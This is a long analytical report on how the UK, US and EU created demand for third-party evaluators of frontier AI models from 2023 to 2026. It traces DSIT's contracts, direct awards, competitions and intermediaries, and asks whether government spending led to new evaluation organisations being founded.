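# Government demand for outside evaluators of frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

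## What is an outside evaluator, and how can a government create demand for one?

An outside evaluator, or third-party evaluator, is an organisation other than the model's developer or a government body that tests frontier AI models or builds the tests. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can get it to do despite its safeguards. It might check whether the model can break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people who oversee it.

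In 2023 most of this testing took place inside the companies. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the companies' results. A few weeks earlier the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team inside DSIT, had argued in its first progress report that a "neutral third party" should develop the tests. The Taskforce seems to have mainly meant itself, which as a government team is not an outside evaluator, but it also invited outside organisations to come forward.

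The UK, the US and the European Commission have since turned to organisations outside government for help with testing, and new evaluators have set up. Whether government demand led to their founding depends on what evaluators sell, when the government buyers appeared, and how their money, or the prospect of it, could reach prospective founders.

### What an evaluator delivers

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes, for example, a task in which the model receives example files for converting data from one format to another. The model has to infer the conversion rules and write a short program that applies them. A skilled person takes about 56 minutes to do this.

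An evaluator who sells such a task has to supply a reference solution, an automated grader and a human baseline along with the question. The reference solution, here a program that does the conversion correctly, shows that the task can be solved. Without it, if every model fails, the fault may lie in the task. The automated grader is software that checks the model's answer and returns a pass or a score, which lets the buyer repeat the test cheaply. Kwa and colleagues, working at the evaluator METR, ran each task about eight times per model. The human baseline records how people with the relevant skills did on the same task and how long they took.

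Government buyers ask for the same parts. In late 2024 DSIT wanted simulated corporate networks in which an AI agent could attempt a cyberattack from start to finish. In its notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the UK's public register of government contracts, it asked for the tasks, a solver for each task to show it can be solved, an automated grader, and human baselines with an estimate of the expertise required.

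Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set similar terms for outsiders who submit tests to the UK's testing body. Tests must not need manual grading, and the builder must supply a log in which a model or a person completes at least one sample. They recommend, but do not require, that the builder ask an expert how they would do the task, since experts often have tools that make it much easier than it looks to a non-expert. They also want some confidence that models will not master the test within 12 to 24 months. Tests become less useful as models improve, so a buyer who wants to keep measuring models will need new tests.

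The human baseline is probably the part that outsiders underestimate. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts by people, 2,529 hours in all, mostly by professionals with around five years' experience. On the two suites that held the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Only successful attempts count towards a task's time rating, so nearly half of them yielded none, and for 21 tasks the researchers fell back on their own estimates. They went to this trouble because the human times give the model's score its meaning. They fitted the equation

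p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeeded at it, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The fitted value h is therefore the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For OpenAI's o3, in 2025, it came to about 110 minutes. Without t there is only a percentage of tasks passed, and a reader cannot tell whether the tasks were hard.

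### Building tests, running them, and auditing companies

Building a test, running it on a model and auditing a company are separate jobs, and governments pay for them differently.

A builder hands over a product, so a government can buy it at a fixed price or by the piece. DSIT's simulated networks cost £999,600. The UK's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, also ran a bounty programme in late 2024 for tests of how well AI agents work autonomously. It offered £100–200 per hour of development and expected the total for a successful task to be between £3,000 and £15,000. It also offered £2,000 towards computing costs to applicants who reached the building stage. A builder does not need access to unreleased models. DSIT even barred the supplier of its cyber tasks from trying out the task details on any model with logging, presumably to keep the details secret.

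Testing a model requires access to it, often before release, which only the developer can give. The UK and US governments both test models with their own staff. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and tests leading models before and after release. Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 under agreements with developers, who frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. These agreements give the government access to models, but they are not purchases, and outside evaluators earn nothing from them. Outside organisations can also run tests if a developer gives them access. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had done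 so for OpenAI and Anthropic before the Taskforce named it as a partner in September 2023.

An auditor examines the company as well as the model, checking whether the developer follows its own safety policy, does the tests it promised and keeps its controls working. In a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The companies would presumably pay for this work.

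A government can therefore create work for builders by spending money. Outsiders who want to run tests or audit companies also need the developer to give them access, and rules and public pressure matter more than money in getting it.

### The government buyers and their names

Three public bodies matter most, and two of them have changed their names more than once.

- April 2023: the UK government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, by Infosecurity Magazine's account. The IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* puts its creation in June instead.
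- 7 September 2023: the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced its first outside partners.
- 2 November 2023: the UK turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The US announced an institute of the same name that week.
- 24 January 2024: the European Commission set up its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The decision took effect on 21 February, before the formal adoption of the Act itself, as The Decoder's *EU AI law gains momentum* notes. The AI Office has kept its name.
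- 14 February 2025: the UK body became the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- 3 June 2025: the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a plan set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Its tasks include voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators.
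- 29 September 2026: President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day the US body appeared in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* under a new abbreviation, short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The US body may be about to change again. On 12 October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration plans to move three of the body's senior officials to the White House. This report calls the two bodies "the UK institute" and "the US institute" throughout, despite these changes.

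An organisation that already existed in April 2023 cannot have been founded in response to a purchase by any of the three bodies. At most, its founders guessed that governments would one day want such work.

### How demand reaches an evaluator

Government demand is the money evaluators receive because a government buys their work or because its rules make developers buy it. Founders can also act because they expect either to happen. Each of these three routes would leave different evidence.

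The simplest way for a government to create demand is to buy evaluations under contract. A purchase can have caused an evaluator's founding only if the tender came before the founding, or at least before the founders committed themselves. That order of dates is weak evidence by itself, because many other events in 2023 could have prompted a founding. The evidence would be stronger if government contracts made up the new organisation's early income, if its founders wrote at the time that a tender had prompted them, or if it closed when the contract ended. A record of similar work for other customers counts against the claim, and ARC Evals had such a record. A purchase can also draw an existing firm into the field, as it did with Trail of Bits, another of the Taskforce's first partners, which was already a leading cybersecurity firm.

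A rule creates demand indirectly, by requiring developers to hire outside testers or auditors. In Europe, the AI Act is the obvious candidate. If a rule is creating demand, developers should sign their first contracts once the duty has a start date, and new evaluators should offer services that match the rule's wording. Developers the rule does not cover should not increase their buying in the same way. The rule explains less of the demand if developers were already paying for the same tests voluntarily, and it may explain none if they can meet the duty with their own staff. This route is harder to check than direct government purchases, because contracts between private companies seldom appear in a public register.

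People can found evaluation organisations because they expect government demand, before any government has bought anything. In September 2023 the Taskforce invited any organisation that could "step up" to get in touch, and added that it needed more technical organisations to support it. A reader could reasonably have expected contracts to follow. The White House accord of 2026 may have a similar effect on would-be auditors, although it is voluntary. Because the demand is only a forecast at this stage, the evidence that it influenced founders has to be a document from the time, such as a business plan, grant application or launch announcement that names the contracts or rules they were counting on. A cluster of foundings between an announcement and the first purchases would be weaker evidence, because ChatGPT's release, which the UK minister compared to Sputnik, had already drawn attention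 to the same risks and could have prompted the foundings on its own. A plan that predates the announcements, or that would have worked without a government customer, is evidence against expectation as the cause. So, to a lesser degree, is a founder's failure to mention expected demand until the contracts had arrived, because foresight is easy to claim afterwards.

### Research gaps

The rival explanation is that founders were responding to a research gap, meaning a question that matters for AI safety and that too few people are studying. If so, they started because nobody else was doing the work, and looked for money afterwards.

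Governments also look for gaps, which blurs the line between demand and a gap. DSIT wrote in the UK institute's founding paper that the institute would focus on research that others in academia or industry could not or would not take forward. The institute offered a bounty, for example, for tests of whether an AI system can copy itself across the internet. An organisation founded to build such a test would have been both meeting government demand and filling a gap. Grants blur the line further. At the time of the bounty, the institute was also offering up to £200,000 per project for research on how to reduce the risks of AI across society. This was public money, but the government was funding a field of study rather than ordering a test to its own specification.

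It therefore makes more sense to ask how different each evaluator would have been without the government than to sort evaluators into those created by demand and those created by a gap. Some might not exist, and others might have started a year later, stayed smaller or tested something else. The most informative cases are those in which the two motives would lead to different choices. An organisation that keeps working on a neglected question no government will pay for is motivated by the gap, while one that enters a crowded field soon after a tender is more likely motivated by the money.

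### What public records can and cannot show

A contract notice normally gives the buyer, the supplier, the requirement, the value and the dates. These notices, grant announcements, company registration dates and founders' statements are together enough to establish which organisations existed at a given time and, in many cases, who paid whom.

For a question about an evaluator's founding, the relevant date is when suppliers first heard of the tender, and approved suppliers may hear of it long before the public does. Bidding for DSIT's simulated networks closed on 20 December 2024, DSIT awarded the contract on 10 January 2025, and the contract period ran from 13 March to 30 April. The award notice came out on 26 June, so dating the demand by that notice would place it eight weeks after the contract had ended.

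Published contract values can also be misleading. The Contracts Finder (2024) entry for an early cyber evaluation contract that DSIT awarded without competition lists two values, £293,151 and £195,434. DSIT amended the value in April 2024 and apparently left the old figure in the award details.

No register records founders' motives. Their own statements are the closest evidence, but founders write for an audience. A founder who wants a government contract has reason to stress what governments need, while one applying to a charitable foundation has reason to stress what everyone else neglects. The absence of a contract from the register also doesn't prove that an evaluator received no public money. Some national security work is secret, and the US institute's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. Public money can also pass through a contractor that finds and pays other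 organisations to do the evaluation work. The register then names the contractor and may not name the evaluators.

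## What did the UK institute buy in its first months?

From July 2023 to March 2024, DSIT signed at least ten contracts for evaluation work, worth about £2.6 million in total, with seven outside suppliers. The work was at first for the Taskforce and then for the UK institute that replaced it. Eight of the ten contracts were direct awards, made without a competition, and DSIT's stated reason each time was that nobody else could do the work. If that was true, the suppliers already had the skills, so DSIT's purchases cannot explain why those organisations existed.

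### From public services to model testing

When the government launched the Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, it seems to have planned to spend the money on things other than evaluations. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, set out plans to invest in infrastructure for foundation models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and in procurement for public services. One aim was to create opportunities for domestic innovation. Ministers expected the first public service pilots within six months. They also promised work on making the models safe and reliable but did not mention paying anyone to test them, so a founder reading the announcement that spring would have had little reason to expect the government to buy evaluations.

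By September the Taskforce had turned to neutral testing so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework", as its chair, Ian Hogarth, put it in the first progress report. He had few people to write the tests. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. By the end of October the research team had a combined 150 years of experience, but Hogarth conceded in the second report that the government could not match the companies' pay.

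The Taskforce also had a deadline to show its first results, the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK was hosting on 1 and 2 November. It had promised ten-minute demonstrations there on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hiring specialists in cybersecurity or biology would have taken months, so the Taskforce needed organisations that could start at once. This presumably explains its September call for outsiders to "step up".

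### Eleven partners, three with published contracts

The Frontier AI Taskforce named 11 partners in under two months. It named six in September: ARC Evals (the non-profit later renamed METR), Trail of Bits, the AI safety lab Redwood Research, the research institute RAND, the Center for AI Safety, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on how to govern new technology. In October it added the British AI-testing company Advai, the American biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and the London AI company Faculty. The last two partners, announced in its second report on 30 October, were Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenMined, which builds software for managing access to models and data.

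DSIT published contracts with Trail of Bits, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, three of the 11 partners. No contract notice has turned up for the other eight. Some of them may never have had a contract, because "partnership" covered several kinds of arrangement. The two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the Taskforce on secondment. The Center for AI Safety was to help the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community, which is not evaluation work. OpenMined announced its partnership without mentioning payment.

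Advai probably had a contract. The government's October announcement, reposted in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), described the deals with Advai, Gryphon and Faculty as "new contracts". Advai's may have been too small for Find a Tender, where the UK publishes larger contracts. Smaller ones go on Contracts Finder and can be hard to trace. In *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), for example, DSIT explained that it had first published the contract only on Contracts Finder because the value was below the Find a Tender threshold. It published the contract again when a variation raised the value above the threshold.

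ARC Evals and Apollo Research matter most here because evaluating frontier models was their main business. The Taskforce said it would work closely with ARC Evals on risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit, and that it had been working with Apollo on the risk of losing human control over AI. Searches for METR (ARC Evals's later name) and for Apollo Research found no contract with either. They may have worked unpaid, or under agreements that DSIT did not publish.

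DSIT may have paid for Apollo's work through Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit. In February 2024 DSIT paid Rethink Priorities £155,012 for suites of test tasks, according to DSIT's notice *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI* (2024). Rethink Priorities also acted as a fiscal sponsor, which means it held money and signed contracts for younger projects, and Apollo began as one of these. The notice doesn't mention Apollo. It gives the UK as the place of performance, which would fit London-based Apollo, but DSIT gave the same location for Gryphon, a firm in Maryland.

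### The contracts

These are the ten contracts whose supplier is known. Where DSIT published no start date, the table gives the date on the award notice.

| Supplier | Dates | Value | Work | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July–21 August 2023 | £164,700 | Cyber evaluations | Framework |
| Trail of Bits | 4–18 September 2023 | £88,000 | Cyber evaluations | Framework |
| Faculty | 5 September–3 November 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research services | Direct award |
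| Trail of Bits | 18 September–30 October 2023 | £406,100 | Cyber evaluations | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | Notice: 1 January 2024 | £255,600 | Evaluation of guardrails | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | Notice: 18 January 2024 | £235,084 | Biology evaluations with tools | Direct award |
| Gryphon Scientific | Notice: 23 January 2024; ended 8 April | £392,487, raised from £267,618 | Analysis and research for safety programmes | Direct award |
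| Pattern Labs | 1 February–25 April 2024 | £293,151, raised from £195,434 | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis, advice | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | Notice: 15 February 2024 | £155,012 | Suites of test tasks | Direct award |
| Turing Innovations | Notice: 12 March 2024 | £160,750 | Red teaming with human experts | Direct award |

Trail of Bits received £914,400, more than a third of the total. Its first three contracts look like one project that DSIT bought in instalments. DSIT hired the firm in July to develop "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities" (DSIT, 2023), six weeks before the Taskforce announced the start of the collaboration. DSIT used the same description for a two-week contract in September (DSIT, 2023) and for a third contract covering the next six weeks. The full title of the third, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities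 on National Security* (DSIT, 2023), includes "Phase 1B, Month 2-3". The price rose from about £41,000 a week in the first contract to about £68,000 in the third.

DSIT evidently timed the contracts around the summit. By the dates in DSIT (2023), the third Trail of Bits contract ended two days before the summit opened. Faculty's contract ended the day after the summit closed, and DSIT's entry for it on Contracts Finder (2023) links to the summit's web page. It is less clear what Faculty did for £487,325. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* describes the work only as a "link to a unique capability Faculty have".

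In early 2024 the institute spread its money more widely, signing six contracts with six suppliers. DSIT paid FutureHouse, a San Francisco lab that builds AI for biology research, for "tool-enabled bio evals", presumably tests of what a model can do in biology with access to software or databases (DSIT, 2024). DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) covers a fourth contract for Trail of Bits, to test the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, did red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

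DSIT increased the value of two of these contracts by half while they were running. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) lists the original Gryphon contract at about $334,500. DSIT's *Variation to “Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety* (2024) added about $167,000 and four weeks. If the weekly rate stayed the same, the original contract would have lasted eight weeks and begun in mid-January. Gryphon therefore probably did its October 2023 work for the Taskforce under an earlier agreement, for which no notice has been found.

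The dates on the early 2024 notices are also inexact. DSIT (2024) recorded that a contract with Pattern Labs, a security company, was awarded on 15 January and started on 1 February. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) gave the signing date of the same contract as 9 February, which was the day the department published the notice and eight days after the work started. The FutureHouse, Gryphon and Rethink Priorities notices also give the day of publication as the day of signing, so those contracts may have begun earlier too.

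Stotles, a company that collects public contract data, lists three awards beyond the ten contracts, all apparently from around January 2024. One was £289,800 for automated biology benchmarking, and another was £220,000 for a "human uplift study", which measures how much a model helps people with a task. The third, to an unknown supplier, was for work that included a "jailbreaking pipeline", meaning software for getting past a model's safeguards. It is titled "1054475". DSIT titled the FutureHouse notice "235084", which was that contract's value in pounds, so the third award was probably worth £1,054,475, which would make it the largest of the period. The three awards would bring the total to about £4.2 million, compared with £100 million in launch funding.

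Despite the April talk of domestic innovation, only about a quarter of DSIT's £2.6 million in identifiable spending went to British suppliers, Faculty and Turing Innovations. The rest went to suppliers with American addresses, although the UK share would be somewhat larger if Apollo did the work under the Rethink Priorities contract.

### How a direct award works

In an open competition, the buyer publishes what it needs, suppliers bid and the buyer compares the bids. In a direct award, the buyer approaches a supplier it has already chosen, agrees the work and the price, and publishes a notice after making the award. DSIT listed price as the award criterion in each of the eight cases, but it received only one tender each time.

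The first two Trail of Bits contracts were instead call-offs from a framework agreement, a standing arrangement with suppliers that the government has approved in advance. A department can run a short competition among those suppliers or buy directly from one of them. Contracts Finder gives both the same label, so Trail of Bits may not have faced a competitor for these contracts either.

A public body needs a legal reason to award a contract without competition. For all eight direct awards, DSIT cited Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which applies when competition is "absent for technical reasons". Each time, it said that only the named company could supply the services. A 2025 notice on Find a Tender, apparently under newer law, sets out a similar test, which requires that only one supplier can do what the buyer needs and that the buyer has no reasonable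 alternative.

DSIT did not say what the technical reasons were. It used nearly identical wording for cyber evaluations, biology tests and expert red teaming, and its own purchases make it hard to believe literally that only one supplier could do each job. According to DSIT, only Trail of Bits could supply its cyber evaluations in September 2023, and only Trail of Bits could evaluate guardrails in January 2024. By February, only Pattern Labs could supply "cyber evaluation, safeguarding analysis and advisory work", though safeguarding analysis sounds close to evaluating guardrails. The detailed requirements may have differed in ways the short public descriptions don't show. Still, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records four bids for a July 2024 tender for chemistry and biology benchmarks, only months after DSIT had named FutureHouse as the sole possible supplier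 of its biology evaluations.

More plausibly, each company was the only one DSIT knew of that could start in time. The earlier contracts may have created part of Trail of Bits' advantage. The firm had already spent six weeks building the evaluations when DSIT made its first direct award to it, and a newcomer would have had to start again.

### What direct awards mean for new organisations

On either reading, a supplier had to exist, and DSIT had to know about it, before it could get a contract. DSIT did not advertise these eight awards, so nobody could have founded a company to win one. It published the first Trail of Bits contract on 21 August 2023, the day the contract ended.

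The suppliers with a longer history fit this pattern best. Trail of Bits, for example, could have Heidy Khlaaf lead its work for the Taskforce. She had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. The partner Advai is similar, although earlier demand from a different part of government may well have helped to build it. Advai (2023) says it was founded in 2020 and counts itself among the most successful companies to have come through the Defence and Security Accelerator, a UK government scheme that funds ideas for defence.

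The awards could still have encouraged other people to found evaluators. By 6 October 2023 DSIT had published four contracts worth a total of £1.15 million, so anyone following the registers could see that it was paying for this work. DSIT's claim that only one company could supply each service would also have been good news for a founder, since it implied there were almost no competitors. This is the expectation route again, and it could not have started in earnest before that autumn.

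### Did a first contract keep Pattern Labs going?

A government contract can also keep a young company from closing, in which case the government has helped create the supply of evaluators even though it founded none of them. Pattern Labs is the best candidate for this among the early suppliers. PublicTechnology reported in autumn 2024 that the company's LinkedIn profile still described it as "operating in stealth mode", meaning it was not yet promoting itself to the public. DSIT had found it at least nine months earlier, presumably through personal contacts.

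The new deal of nearly £500,000 that PublicTechnology reported was separate from the February 2024 contract. DSIT's *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024) gives the new deal's value as £459,875 and its start date as 17 September 2024. The work was to develop new attacks on AI systems and protections against them. Another Pattern Labs contract, for cyber evaluations, started the same day. DSIT (2024) put its value at £459,000 and bought it through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of suppliers among whom a department can run quick competitions. The values are almost identical, but the tasks and bidding deadlines differ, so these appear to be two contracts rather than one that DSIT published twice.

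The contract dates give some support to the idea that the institute may have kept Pattern Labs in business through its first year of public work. The first contract paid £293,151 for 12 weeks' work, and nearly five months then passed before the next known payment could begin. If Pattern Labs had no other income, the first contract would have had to last from February to mid-September. That works out to about £39,000 a month, which could employ a handful of people but cover little else.

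Pattern Labs may also have had other customers or investors. The gap makes this more likely, because a company that depended entirely on DSIT would have been in a weak position after April, with no guarantee of winning any of the later contracts, for which bidding closed in early June. Pattern Labs' website offered AI labs confidence that their work "isn't being misused or stolen", so it was evidently looking for private business as well.

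The experience Pattern Labs gained from its first contract may have helped it more than the money. When it bid in June 2024, it had just spent three months working for the institute, and it won two contracts worth a total of £918,875, about three times the value of the first. A rival without that experience would have found it harder to judge what the institute wanted. If the experience did help, the early direct awards also affected who could win DSIT's later competitions.

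## Who won the UK contracts once suppliers had to compete?

From July 2024 DSIT chose most of its evaluation suppliers by competition and spent much more. The twelve contracts with a known supplier and price are worth about £14.3 million, compared with £2.6 million for the ten earlier ones. Rethink Priorities, Pattern Labs and Faculty, which had already received direct awards, won almost half of the money. A further 29% went to two intermediaries hired to find, manage or pay other evaluators. No list of the organisations they paid has been found, so new evaluators may have received as little as 3% of the total or as much as 77%.

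### How the purchasing system works

DSIT bought nearly all of this work through RM6200, the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI. A supplier applies to join, shows that it meets the basic requirements and picks categories, such as "AI Discovery" or "Data and Analytics", that departments can filter by. Most framework agreements close to new suppliers once the government has made its selection, but a dynamic purchasing system stays open, so a company founded in 2024 could join and start bidding that year. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page from GCA, the government's central purchasing agency, lists the contract templates.

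To buy something, a department filters the list, invites the matching suppliers to bid, scores the bids and signs an order form with the winner. The standard terms, which appear in the Crown Prosecution Service's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), guarantee members no quantity or value of work. The government pays each member one penny, which makes the membership contract legally binding.

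Under the same terms, the department pays within 30 days of receiving a valid invoice and can end an order on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. It owns any new intellectual property the supplier creates, which the supplier may use only to do the job. A start-up that built a set of tests on these terms could not sell the same tests to an AI company afterwards. Departments can vary the terms. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), an order form signed with Faculty in December 2024, gave the institute ownership of the work but gave Faculty a perpetual licence to reuse it, subject to the institute's right to object.

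Outsiders can easily miss a competition of this kind. For its chemistry and biology benchmarks in July 2024, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial recorded that it needed no public notice because it was buying through RM6200. DSIT (2025) published its contract with Smarter Society, one of the two intermediaries, exactly a year after bidding closed and six months after the contract ended. Someone thinking of founding an evaluator in late 2024 would have had to join the list, or know somebody on it, to see how much DSIT was buying.

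### The contracts

The table covers the twelve contracts, including the two for Pattern Labs that started in September 2024. A dash means no figure was found.

| Supplier | Dates | Value | Bids | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Signed 2 July 2024 | £400,000 | 4 | Chemistry and biology benchmarks |
| Pattern Labs | From 17 September 2024 | £459,875 | – | Attacks on AI systems and protections |
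| Pattern Labs | From 17 September 2024 | £459,000 | – | Cyber evaluations |
| Smarter Society | 21 October 2024–31 March 2025 | £2,300,000 | – | Running a fund for buying evaluations |
| Faculty | 11 November 2024–31 March 2025 | £298,630 | – | Mapping safeguards and attacks |
| Rethink Priorities | 3 December 2024–30 September 2025 | £545,000 | – | Hacking challenges for AI models |
| Capgemini | 19 December 2024–31 March 2025 | £1,875,000 | – | Help with building the evaluation market |
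| Deloitte | Signed 10 February 2025 | £950,000 | 3 | Chemistry and biology evaluations |
| SpecOpsInc | 13 March–30 April 2025 | £999,600 | – | Simulated company networks |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Signed 1 July 2025 | £5,000,000 | 18 | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy |
| Hack The Box | – | £590,500 | – | Simulated infrastructure networks |
| Gray Swan | – | £440,000 | – | Hacking challenges and tests of agent safeguards |

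The table lists Faculty's contract once, although DSIT published it twice on 13 November 2024. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) gives a value of up to £600,000 and describes the work as improving the institute's lists of safeguards and attacks. A second BidStats entry with the same title gives a value of up to £900,000 and describes the work at greater length. Both entries cite order form con_6894 and give the same bidding deadline and contract dates, so they almost certainly refer to one contract.

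The dates of two contracts are uncertain. One went to Hack The Box, which runs an online platform for practising hacking. Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations* lists this award as "WP1", or work package 1. Rethink Priorities' hacking challenges were work packages 2 and 3, so DSIT probably planned all three together in the second half of 2024. Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* lists the other supplier as "Grey Swan Security Inc", presumably the American AI security company Gray Swan. That contract was to write private hacking challenges and measure how easily an attacker could get an AI agent to ignore its safeguards.

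The table leaves out some evaluation work that DSIT bought. Faculty's December 2024 order form, in which DSIT redacted the price, is dated five weeks after the contract in the table and seems to cover separate work. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial also awarded £210,281 for laboratory studies of how much language models help people with biology, but the supplier's name has not been found. The real total is therefore somewhat above £14.3 million.

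### Did the competitions bring in newcomers?

The competitions brought in six new suppliers: Deloitte, Smarter Society, Capgemini, SpecOpsInc, Hack The Box and Gray Swan. Trail of Bits, which had earned the most in the first months, is not among the winners. But the suppliers that had already received direct awards still did best. Pattern Labs, Faculty and the two branches of Rethink Priorities together won £6.8 million, 47% of the total.

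They may have been the best bidders. The largest competition also favoured experience, since DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. When Rethink Priorities won, it was already writing cyber tests for the institute, so it may have had the same advantage Pattern Labs had a year earlier.

The number of bids is known for three contracts. There were four bids in July 2024, three in February 2025 and 18 in July 2025. Of the 18 bidders, 13 were small or medium-sized enterprises, which is probably the best evidence that many small firms were ready to sell evaluations to the UK government by mid-2025. The increase in bids is weaker evidence that the number of evaluators had grown, because the July 2025 contract was worth more than twelve times as much as the 2024 one and covered different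 work, which would attract more bidders even in an unchanged market. The February 2025 contract, Deloitte's second, was worth £950,000. DSIT advertised it openly, according to its *AISI ChemBio* (2025), so the low number of bids was not the result of a closed list. Chemistry and biology tests need experts to write questions and grade answers, and perhaps few suppliers could provide them.

The description "small or medium-sized" also includes any firm with fewer than 250 staff, so some of the 13 could have been established consultancies or cybersecurity companies. DSIT does not apply the label consistently either. It classed Rethink Priorities as a small or medium-sized enterprise in its February 2024 notice, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (DSIT, 2024), but not in the entry for the hacking challenges that started that December (DSIT, 2025).

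DSIT did not publish the names of the 17 losing bidders. Their founding dates would help show whether the market had grown, because a company founded to meet government demand can still lose every competition.

### Whom did the intermediaries pay?

Smarter Society, which is not an evaluator, administers grants for government and charities, according to its entry in Enterprise League's business directory, *Smarter Society*. Its contract with DSIT, listed on Stotles, is titled *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*. DSIT said the fund was meant "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". The fund also supported research into when models refuse harmful requests and how users get around the refusals.

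The £2.3 million almost certainly included money for evaluators as well as Smarter Society's fee. The contract ran for 23 weeks, so its value was about £100,000 a week, far too much for processing applications. DSIT also set an upper limit of £5.3 million, which makes more sense for a fund that might grow than for a fee.

The AI Security Institute's own bounty programme is the most likely destination for part of this money. The dates fit well. Smarter Society's contract began on 21 October 2024, and the institute was answering applicants' questions by 6 November. The deadline for submitting work was 15 March 2025, 16 days before the contract ended. However, no known document connects Smarter Society to the bounty, and no list of winners has turned up.

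The bounty probably did not use up the whole fund. The £2.3 million would have paid for about 150 successful tasks at £15,000 each, the top of the normal range, or more than 750 at the bottom of the range. The institute extended the application deadline because of "higher-than-expected interest", but its technical staff had to review each submission and give feedback, and they are unlikely to have got through hundreds of finished tasks in three months. The rest of the money may have gone to larger purchases, to the work on refusals, or back to DSIT unspent.

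Bounty payments would also have done little to create organisations directly. Individuals could apply, and the institute offered to match them with others who had similar ideas. A payment of £15,000 might cover one person for a couple of months. The programme could still have led to a new evaluator if two people who met through it later set one up together, but no example of this has turned up.

The second intermediary, Capgemini, is a large consultancy. Its contract contains the clearest official evidence that the UK government wanted to create a supply of evaluators. DSIT (2025) wrote that the institute "is seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. DSIT wanted a "Strategic Business Partner" to support this aim flexibly and quickly. The Smarter Society contract had the narrower aim of getting more tests,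 which existing suppliers can provide without any new organisation starting up.

The sentence about the marketplace is good evidence of what DSIT intended, but it came too late to explain why anyone founded an evaluator in 2023. Bidding for the Capgemini contract closed on 12 November 2024, more than a year after the Taskforce had named its first partners. A founder could have responded to the sentence in 2025, although by then DSIT had committed only £1.875 million and 15 weeks to the work.

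Capgemini may not have paid any evaluators. DSIT's description does not make clear whether Capgemini would hire the partners itself or only help DSIT find and manage them. If it only helped, the £1.875 million would have paid mostly for its own consultants' time. Capgemini's other contracts for work with the institute make this plausible. DSIT (2024) hired the company under an earlier £4.5 million contract to give the institute access to AI specialists. A later contract, worth £4.08 million for the year to March 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2025), was for "business change services", including help setting up the institute as an arm's-length body. The three contracts come to almost £10.5 million, more than Rethink Priorities, Pattern Labs and Faculty together won in the competitions.

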